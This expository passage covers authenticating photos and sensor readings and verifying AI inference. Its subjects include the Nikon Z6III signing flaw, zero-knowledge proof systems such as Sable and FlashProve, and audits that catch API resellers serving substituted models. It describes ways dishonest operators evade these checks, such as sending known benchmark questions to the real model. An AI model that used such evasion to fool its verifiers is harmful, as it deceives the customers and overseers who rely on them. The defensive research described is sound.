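### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign pictures under C2PA. Nikon aimed the signing service mainly at media organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust. About a week later, Nikon had to suspend the service.

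Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6III, found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. Its multiple exposure mode merges several frames into one picture, and the camera would sign the merged picture as its own even if one of the frames came from elsewhere. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the suspension the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

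The signature was genuine and the hash was correct, but the camera's software signed the data without first establishing that all of it had come from the sensor. He therefore did not have to break the cryptography or steal the key.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then revoked the certificates, declaring them invalid before they expired. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces an email in which Nikon told customers that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance."

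Revoking the certificates also took away honest photographers' proof of where their pictures came from. C2PA lets an issuer revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, based on their time-stamps, so that pictures from before a theft can stay valid. That option was little help here because the flaw had existed since the first day of the service.

The forgeries could still pass because the usual validators included code to check for revocation but did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues tested a signed AI image from a Z6III with two validators. Adobe's reported that the signature was valid and the other that it was invalid, but neither flagged the revocation.

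C2PA made it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, out of concern for privacy, because the check involves asking an online service about the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal less about the person checking, but C2PA forbids such lists.

PetaPixel reported the revocation in September 2025, but Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November. Horshack's own certificate, at least, must have been revoked by 22 September, when PetaPixel reported that his pictures failed the forced check. Nikon does not seem to have restored the service by October 2026. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists shooting improvements and bug fixes in firmware 2.01, but nothing about authenticity.

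The problems with validators go beyond Nikon's bad firmware release. Golaszewski and colleagues also describe a picture from an Arizona state pilot project that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA's product certification programme also relies mostly on self-reporting by manufacturers. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but they advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

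### Signing inside the sensor

An obvious response to the Nikon flaw is to sign earlier. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a design in which an authenticated sensor sends its data over a protected hardware path to a secure enclave, a kind of trusted execution environment. The enclave processes and signs the picture, producing an ordinary C2PA manifest with extra assertions about how the camera captured the picture.

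The iPhone 18 Pro, on sale since 18 September 2026, goes further by signing the raw data in the camera sensor. Apple (2026) criticises systems based on C2PA for attaching provenance only after capture, which leaves a viewer unable to detect a failure in the chain of edits. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains that the sensor signs with its own secret key, and the phone's security processor signs part of the record with a second key. Apple has a list of which sensor it built into which phone, so nobody can move a genuine sensor into another device and pass off its output. Apple's servers check all this before they turn the data into a viewable picture and sign it.

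The phone dates a picture using signed times from Apple rather than its own clock. It stores the latest one it received before the capture and fetches another afterwards, so the picture must have been taken between the two. If the phone was offline for a week, the two times are a week apart.

This closes the gap that Horshack used, but it requires trusting one company with nearly everything. Apple certifies the keys, keeps the list, develops the picture and decides where the feature works. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that the feature was unavailable in China at launch, and that iPhones in the EU could not capture such pictures.

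### Proving an edit

A newspaper usually crops or brightens a picture before printing it. An AI model also rarely receives the original, because software first shrinks the picture to the model's input size. Any such change gives the file a new hash, so the camera's signature is valid only for the original file, which the recipient doesn't have.

Under C2PA, the editing program can sign a new manifest that names the original as an *ingredient*. The recipient then has to trust the program. Balan and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the program could forge signatures on any image.

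A zero-knowledge proof can replace that trust. The prover shows that it knows an original picture O and a camera signature σ for which

Verify(pk, H(O), σ) = 1 and P = f(O)

where pk is the camera's public key, H is the hash function, P is the edited picture and f is a permitted edit. The verifier sees P but not O. A newspaper could blur a witness's face this way and prove that it changed nothing else.

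PhotoProof (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) was an early system for proving that a picture came from a signed original through only permitted edits, however many there were. Generating the proof took 306 seconds for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. At the same rate per pixel, a 24-megapixel photograph would take more than five days.

*ZK-IMG* (2022) was about 100 times faster. The photographer publishes the hash and signature of the original, and proves that the edited picture was made from the picture with that hash. The edited picture can stay hidden too, with only its hash published. This lets a photographer prove that a picture exists before releasing it. The hidden picture can also be the input to another proof, for instance that a particular model processed it, which would connect the first of the four claims to the second.

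VerITAS (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) made such proofs practical for pictures of about 30 megapixels. The hard part with originals that large is proving the link to the signature, because the signature covers all of the original data. VerITAS has a new proof method for this step. It takes just over 13 minutes for a 90-megabyte picture signed by a camera, which is fast enough for publishing news photos but too slow for a car's decision to brake.

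None of these systems checks whether an edit is misleading. If cropping is permitted, a crop that removes one side of a fight will pass verification.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) extends the method from the pixels to the manifest, so a photographer can hide an assertion and still prove something about it. One use is to prove that a picture resembles the one its credentials describe, which makes it harder to copy a watermark onto a different picture and claim the original's history.

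### Other kinds of sensor

Signing is much less common outside cameras. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added live video and more file types, including an audio format, but a file format that can hold a signature does not mean that microphones produce one. Canon says it is exploring uses in healthcare. There is little evidence so far that makers of microphones, robots or medical sensors routinely sign individual readings in a form that outsiders can check.

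Many devices protect their readings in transit. The control units in a modern car, for example, often attach a *message authentication code*, a value computed with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The code lets the braking computer reject messages from an impostor. But it is poor evidence for an investigator. Anyone who can check the code can also produce one, so the braking computer could have written the sensor's message itself.

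A signature avoids this, since checking it takes only the public key. But signing takes more computing power, which matters for a sensor with a tiny battery or thousands of readings a second. Such a sensor could hash each second's readings together and sign the hash.

### Authentic but false

A camera with perfect security can still photograph a screen. The signature will be valid, but the picture may show something that never happened. Sony's paid Camera Verify service is meant to detect this by checking that the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. This check would help a newsroom but not an agent that approves expenses, because a genuine receipt is also flat.

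Readings can also be false without deception. Sleeping on a glucose sensor can put enough pressure on it to cause a false low reading, which could explain the 62 at 03:12.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee named a faulty sensor as one of several contributing factors. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had two sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.

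A flight-control program called MCAS took its reading from that sensor alone. It repeatedly pushed the nose down, as Boeing had designed it to do at such an angle, until the pilots lost control. If every step had been signed and logged, all four claims would have passed, because the sensor produced the reading, the approved software computed the command, the design permitted it, and the tail moved as commanded.

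The right-hand sensor was working. The redesigned software, which American regulators approved in 2020, compares the two sensors' readings and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a safe way to carry on without either. With three sensors, the software can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

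Voting relies on sensors failing independently, but they may not, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at almost the same angle. The computers accepted the two matching readings and rejected the working sensor. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

A *plausibility check* compares a reading with what is physically possible or with other measurements. If glucose appears to fall from 140 to 62 in five minutes, a sensor error is more likely than a real drop, and a fingertip blood test can confirm which it is. These checks miss slow drift because each reading looks reasonable next to the last. Tighter limits catch more drift but also reject more readings from real emergencies.

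Calibration detects drift by comparing the sensor with a known reference and recording the result. That record must also be verifiable. Lion Air's engineers had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash, and a test after installation should have exposed the error. An engineer gave the investigators photographs as evidence of the test, but they concluded that those of the test readings did not show the accident aircraft. A signed camera could have established when the pictures were taken. To link them to that aircraft, the investigators would have needed further evidence, such as a test result signed by the aircraft's own computer.

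## Cryptographic proofs of inference in FlashProve and Sable

A signed reading shows where the input came from, but not which model processed it. The second of the four claims is that the stated model computed the output from that input. Two systems from November 2026 can prove this for large language models. MoonMath.ai built Sable, and Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. With either system, the verifier doesn't have to rerun the model or trust the operator's hardware, but the prover has to do far more computing than running the model takes.

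Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the model's weights and r is a *seed*, a number that fixes every random choice along the way. F is the exact procedure that turns these into a reply. The operator publishes a commitment to W in advance. The verifier knows the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the seed, and the proof shows that the committed weights produce exactly that reply.

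### Checking a matrix product

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying *matrices*, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies them by B and then by A:

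Br = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)

A(Br) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)

Multiplying the claimed C by r gives (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3), which is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239.

The check multiplies that error of 1 by the second random number, so the error stays hidden only if that number is 0. If the verifier draws from 0 to 100, the chance of missing the error is 1 in 101. The chance of missing any other wrong product is at most the same, and a second check with fresh numbers lowers this bound to about 1 in 10,000.

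Multiplying two square matrices of width n in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². At a width of 5,120, the width of the main model Solberg tested, the check needs about 1,700 times fewer multiplications.

The prover must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (2, 3), it could claim (46, 48) as the second row, which is wrong but also gives 236. A live verifier can wait for C before picking r. For a proof that anyone can check later, the prover derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so changing C also changes r.

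### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds's check still requires the verifier to have all of A and B, and B may be a secret table of weights. The *sumcheck protocol*, from the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a whole table to a claim about a single value.

Take a table with the four entries 1, 2, 4 and 7. The polynomial

g(x, y) = 1 + 3x + y + 2xy

encodes it, because g(0,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 2, g(1,0) = 4 and g(1,1) = 7. Unlike the table, the polynomial also has values at other points, such as g(5,4), and the protocol depends on this. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so that after 100 the numbers start again at 0.

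The prover claims that the four entries add up to 14.

1. The prover adds up over y and leaves x open. It sends g₁(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 3 + 8x.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 3 + 11 = 14. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = 43.
3. The prover sends g₂(y) = g(5, y) = 16 + 11y.
4. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 16 + 27 = 43. It picks a random value for y, say 4, and computes g₂(4) = 60.
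5. The verifier obtains g(5,4) and checks that it is 60.

Now suppose the prover claims 15. It can't send 3 + 8x, which would fail the check in step 2, so it sends something like 3 + 9x. At x = 5 this gives 48, but 3 + 8x gives 43. To pass step 4, the prover needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 48, such as 16 + 16y. At y = 4 that gives 80, which fails the check in the last step.

Two different lines meet in at most one point, so in each round the prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance that the verifier picks that point. Sable draws its random numbers for these rounds from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. The number of rounds also grows slowly with the size of the table, and a table with a billion entries needs only 30.

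Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the same protocol works for the product AB. At the end, the verifier needs one value of the polynomial for A and one of the polynomial for B. If B holds weights, the prover *opens* the commitment at the required point, which means it supplies the value there along with evidence that it comes from the committed weights. If A is the output of the model's previous layer, the prover must next prove that the value for A is correct. The proof therefore works backwards, layer by layer, from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

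### Lookups and exact arithmetic

Some steps in a language model are neither additions nor multiplications. For example, *softmax* uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The usual solution is to compute such a function in advance for every permitted input and store the results in a public table. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

To see how, let single numbers stand for the pairs. The table contains 3, 5 and 8, and the prover used 3, 5 and 3. The prover reports how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks at a random point z that

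1/(z−3) + 1/(z−5) + 1/(z−3) = 2/(z−3) + 1/(z−5) + 0/(z−8)

If the prover had used a 4, the left side would contain 1/(z−4), and no set of counts on the right could match it except at a few unlucky values of z. The prover can use sumcheck to prove these sums as well, so the verifier doesn't have to add them up.

Arithmetic modulo a prime creates loopholes here. Modulo 101, using the forbidden 4 101 times adds 101/(z−4), which is zero, so the check misses it. This affects Sable in practice because its prime is about 2.1 billion and a typical proof makes 108 billion lookups. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into groups smaller than the prime. Ordinary sums have a similar problem, since 60 + 60 = 19 modulo 101, so Sable has to prove a limit on every intermediate value to ensure that none wraps around. In one of Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a forged computation but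 accepted it after he removed one of these limits from the code.

Most language models use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) change the order depending on how many requests they handle at once. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which *token* (a word or piece of a word) the model picks, and that affects every token after it.

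A proof needs exactly one correct result for each input. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the original model with a version that uses only integers and specifies how every rounding is done. The operator has to serve this version to customers, because a proof about it does not cover replies from the original.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to avoid this by proving replies from ordinary floating-point servers without changing how they run. The system accepted all of about 3.8 million pieces of honest computation from five models and passed a set of 14 cheating tests. If this holds up, operators could prove the answers they already serve. But the main timing is 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open.

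### Sable

Solberg tested Sable mainly on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. One GPU took 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for a 4,096-token sequence, which consisted of a long prompt and a 16-token reply. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the proof costs 6.4 cents to produce. It is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit floating-point version on a standard server. These timings exclude a one-time setup of about 24 minutes on each new machine. Longer inputs cost more, and a sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents.

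The proof covers every token of the reply, including the random choices. The seed depends on a random number from the client, so the operator can't resample until it gets a reply it likes, though it could refuse requests until the client sends a number that suits it. The proof also covers the rule for when to stop. If a model writes "Give two units unless the patient has just exercised" and the server cuts the sentence off after "units", Sable's verifier would reject the shorter reply.

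The integer model is less accurate than the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the two models agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, while an ordinary 8-bit version agreed with the original at 95.5%. The difference was smaller on whole tasks. Scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems.

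Small average losses can hide larger changes in behaviour. The integer version of another model, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of 1,319 answers to mathematics problems in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An operator would therefore have to test the integer version separately. More precise arithmetic in one part of Qwen2.5 would recover about a third of the lost accuracy, but Solberg estimates that it would add 30% to the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

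Sable is not zero-knowledge, because the prover opens the commitment by revealing small random samples of an encoded copy of the weights. The encoding is twice as long as the weights, and any half of it is enough to reconstruct them. Each proof reveals 153 of about 4.2 million blocks in each column of the encoding, so after about 19,000 proofs an observer would have enough to recover the whole model. A busy service could produce that many in a day. Solberg therefore recommends the present system only for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors who can handle such large proofs. He plans to wrap each proof in a second, smaller one that hides the weights, but has built only parts of it.

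### FlashProve

FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each token uses only some of the weights, about 16 billion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The prover must first commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

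The prover's 110 tokens per second are mostly prompt tokens. According to Solberg, it handles 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens at a time, which takes 223 seconds. By default, each proof checks only one new token, the most likely one after the input, so a 223-second run checks only 24 new tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that an optional setting checks every token of a reply that the operator has stored, with no measurable loss of speed.

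The optional setting also accepts tokens that were not the most likely ones. Ordinary servers need this leeway. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from a floating-point server matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. Even at 6.8%, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 tries if the mismatches were independent. But accepting these deviations also gives a dishonest operator some room to choose words.

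FlashProve does not check random sampling, so it can't show that the operator drew the tokens fairly. It would also accept the shortened dosing instruction as a valid reply.

FlashProve's security proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. This is an advantage because provers like these depend on many small limits, and a single missing one can let a forgery through. However, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The repository contains a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the Lean guarantees do not extend to the fast one.

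FlashProve is still a research prototype and handles at most 1,024 tokens, which would rule out many medical records. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. It also reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running language models. That ratio is close to Sable's factor of 90 against a standard server, although the models and hardware differ.

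Proving has become much faster since zkLLM, a 2024 system. Solberg reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Per parameter and token, Sable was 40 to 64 times faster at proving Qwen2.5, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. FlashProve does hide them, and it is about as fast as Sable per parameter and token, counting only the parameters each token uses. Some of the speedup came from allowing larger proofs. Anchuri and colleagues measured a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model at 183 kB, and Sable's proofs are hundreds of times larger.

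### Which decisions can wait for a proof

A car at 100 km/h would travel about 2.6 kilometres in the 92.5 seconds that Sable needs. A braking system would use a much smaller model, but the delay would still be too long. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 174 tokens a minute, or a third of a second per token, for GPT-2, a 2019 language model about 260 times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B. Checking a proof takes at least another second, so the car would travel nearly 40 metres before the check finished.

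A fast trading program sends orders within thousandths of a second, so it can't wait for a proof either. But American shares are normally delivered one business day after the trade. A proof could arrive well before then and let a broker stop the delivery, although the price may have moved in the meantime. A large bank transfer could more easily wait two minutes for a proof.

Medical decisions vary more in how much delay they tolerate. A second opinion on a scan often takes hours or days, so a two-minute proof would hardly matter. Glucose sensors typically send a reading every five minutes, and Sable could prove and check one decision in just under two minutes. Since injected insulin acts over hours, that delay would often be tolerable. But if an insulin pump needed a proof before it could stop, and the proof never arrived, for example because the pump had lost its connection, the insulin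 would keep flowing. It would be safer to require proofs only for extra insulin and let the pump stop without one.

For decisions that can't wait, South and colleagues (2024) propose "predict, then prove" in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*. The model answers at once, the system acts on the answer, and the operator produces the proof later. The proof can help an investigator, and the prospect of having to produce it may discourage cheating, but it comes too late to prevent a collision.

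This only works if the operator commits to the prompt, the reply and the seed before it knows the outcome. Otherwise it could look for a different prompt that makes the model give the desired answer. It should give the commitment to an outsider at the time of the decision. An exact integer model always gives the same result, so the operator can still make the proof weeks later if it has kept the inputs and the weights.

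Late proofs also don't have to cover every decision. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, and proving them all at Sable's price would cost about $18 a day per patient. The verifier could instead request proofs of a random 1%, chosen only after the operator has committed to the decisions, for about 18 cents a day. An operator that used a cheaper model for 300 decisions would then have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping notice. A single substitution would usually go unnoticed, so operators should also have to be ready to prove any decision that led to harm. The verifier has to treat a missing proof as a failure, or a dishonest operator could hide substitutions by claiming that files were lost.

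### Questions that a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a reply came from the committed weights, but those weights may not belong to the advertised model. An operator could commit to a cheap model under an expensive model's name and then produce a valid proof for every answer. *Hollow-LLM*, a paper from July 2026, addresses this problem.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and recompute the commitment under Sable. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so they need another way to link the commitment to the model. An auditor could inspect the weights and sign the commitment, or test the model through its public service and demand proofs for the test answers. Later customers could then check that their own proofs refer to the same commitment. The auditor learns that the tested model is the one in service, whatever its name. According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests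 this use for independent evaluators and for regulators who want companies to serve only approved models.

The verifier must also know the whole prompt, because operators often put hidden instructions before the user's text, and these can change the answer as much as a change of model. Sable's verifier needs every token of the model's input, so an operator can't keep its instructions secret from the verifier, and a patient can't keep private any records in the prompt. The verifier can also connect the proof to the sensor by comparing the glucose value in the prompt with the signed reading.

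An inference proof does not show how the model got its weights. A company might have trained it on data it had promised not to use, or on records full of mistakes. Proofs of training address part of this. With ZKAUDIT, a 2024 system, a company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. It can then answer an auditor's question about the hidden data, such as whether it includes a particular copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is correct. The reported cost is $108 to $8,456 per audit. zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, addresses proofs of training for large language models. A hospital would need the training proof to use the same commitment to the weights as the inference proofs, but existing tools often don't allow this. Even with a valid proof of training, mistakes in the records would carry over into the model.

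A valid proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B got about 2,560 of the 14,042 MMLU questions wrong, and an operator could produce a valid proof for each wrong answer.

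## Checking a hosted model by recomputing its answers

FlashProve and Sable need the provider's cooperation and take far more computing than producing the answer. Most customers only send a prompt through an *API*, an interface that lets programs use a model on someone else's computers, and get back text labelled with the model's name. The provider could have used a smaller model, or a *quantized* copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and is cheaper to run.

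Rerunning a prompt on the model a provider claims to use often gives a different answer, even when the claim is true. Auditors have therefore mostly compared large samples of answers, and researchers have only recently found good ways to check individual ones.

### What audits have found

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent 25 prompts about ten times each to a provider and to their own copy of the model, then counted how often two replies to the same prompt had the same character in the same position. If replies from one source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other, the two sources are probably not running the same model. In simulations with quantized and otherwise altered models, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

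Audits in the summer of 2024 tested 31 *endpoints* (one model at one provider) across nine providers of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave measurably different output from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the output of one was about as far from the real Llama model's as GPT-3.5's was.

The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. Quantization, a watermark or a software bug could cause a failure. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimizations that change the output. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

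In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest provider could get past such audits. The statistical test did no better than chance when a quantized model produced only a fifth of the answers. Exam scores also helped little, because quantizing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only lowered its MMLU score from 78.2% to 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

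Newer tests are better at detecting providers that only occasionally substitute another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write at any *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. With 200 requests, two earlier tests never detected a provider that used another model for 10% of its answers. The new test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on honest endpoints.

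That test needs a local copy of the model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid needing one by asking trivial questions, such as picking a number from a list. Each model gives some answers more often than others, so an auditor can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official API. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. However, a hidden instruction in the prompt can trigger the same warning as a different model.

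Resellers, also called relays, seem to be a bigger problem than large hosting companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in use across 187 research papers and audited three. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A hospital that bought access through a reseller could have a good trial report for one model and get its answers from another.

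*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The tests flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and two of the ten that charged the same or more, though with so few relays this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 pairings of relay and model gained or lost a flag, so an audit may be out of date within weeks.

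They also found that four relays returned *tool calls*, the messages a model uses to trigger actions in other software, even though the request had switched tools off. None did so in the second round. This problem matters more for agents than for chatbots.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Rounding makes floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, which is why Sable and FlashProve use integers. Suppose a model's score for the word "suspend" is the sum of 1,000, 0.4 and −1,000, on a machine that keeps three digits. If the machine adds them in that order, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 and gets a total of 0. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 first, it gets 0.4. If "continue" has a score of 0.2, the model stops the insulin only with the second order. Real processors keep more digits, so this only happens when two words are nearly tied.

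The order of addition depends on the *kernel*, the small program that a GPU runs for each operation. A kernel may split a long sum into parts, add up each part and then combine the results. How it splits the sum can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server is handling together. One user's request can therefore change another user's answer. Different GPUs and server software also change the order.

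Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies (cited in Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, *DiFR*, 2025).

In September 2025, Thinking Machines published *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the hardware and software also stay the same, every run gives exactly the same result, so a checker can rerun the prompt and compare the answers. In the company's own test, the kernels raised the time for a batch of 1,000 replies from 26 to 42 seconds. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, added optional batch-invariant modes later that year. A host that competes on speed has a reason to leave these modes off, and they don't help when the checker and the provider have different types of GPU.

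### Replaying an answer

TOPLOC and DiFR, both from 2025, tolerate rounding differences. In both, the checker *replays* the finished answer by feeding it and the prompt into a trusted copy of the model. The copy can process all the tokens at once, so it handles three to five times as many tokens per second as when writing an answer.

TOPLOC compares *activations*, the intermediate numbers inside the model:

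1. While the provider's model writes the reply, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and where they occur. It sends a compact encoding of them with the reply.
2. The checker replays the reply and computes its own activations.
3. If the two sets differ by more than a threshold, the reply fails.

TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues consider too coarse to catch quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses all the activations into a few numbers, using random weights that both sides generate from a shared seed. For the same accuracy, it requires 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

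Their main method, Token-DiFR, checks only the tokens, so the provider sends nothing extra. It works like this:

1. The two sides agree on the model, its settings and the seed.
2. At each position, the provider's model gives every possible token a score. The provider's software adds a random number from the seed to each score and picks the token with the highest total.
3. The checker replays the reply and adds the same random numbers to its own scores.
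4. If the checker's top token is the one in the reply, the *margin* is zero. If not, the margin is the amount by which the checker's token beats the provider's.
5. The checker caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand from honest runs.

In symbols, the margin is

δ = (ℓ_c + T·g_c) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p)

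where ℓ is a token's score, g is its random number, T is the temperature, and c and p stand for the checker's and the provider's token.

Suppose T is 1 and the checker gets 2.1 + 0.5 = 2.6 for "suspend" and 2.4 + 0.19 = 2.59 for "continue". If the provider returned "continue", the margin is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the checker's score for "continue" were 0.6 instead of 2.4, the margin would be 1.81, and rounding rarely causes a difference that large.

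The shared seed makes this check much stricter than asking whether a reply is plausible. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that without a shared seed, a provider can claim that any possible token was the one it happened to draw. When the seed is shared, over 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the checker's exactly. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a simpler check that measures only how likely the tokens are. A provider with a quantized model could defeat that check by adjusting the temperature, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

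### Detection rates and false alarms

The usual measure here is the *AUC*, the chance that a random batch of tokens from a cheating provider scores higher than a random honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR detected a model quantized to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. But that figure averages over all possible thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be useful. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also report a stricter AUC, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested, it came out as follows:

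| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results from earlier tokens quantized to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The honest runs used for these figures came from different types of GPU. When the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software, the checker could detect even the change in temperature from a few thousand tokens.

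Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. It detected the 4-bit model with a strict AUC of 0.99 after two tokens and 1.00 after four. But it did no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed, because activations don't show how the software picked the token.

An unaltered model run on different software can also have a larger margin than a quantized one. In runs that Karvonen and colleagues left out of their main results, the unaltered Qwen model had an average margin of 0.06 when run with a different program, from Hugging Face, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Customers therefore have to decide in advance which software is acceptable when they set a threshold, or they will either accuse honest providers or miss quantized models.

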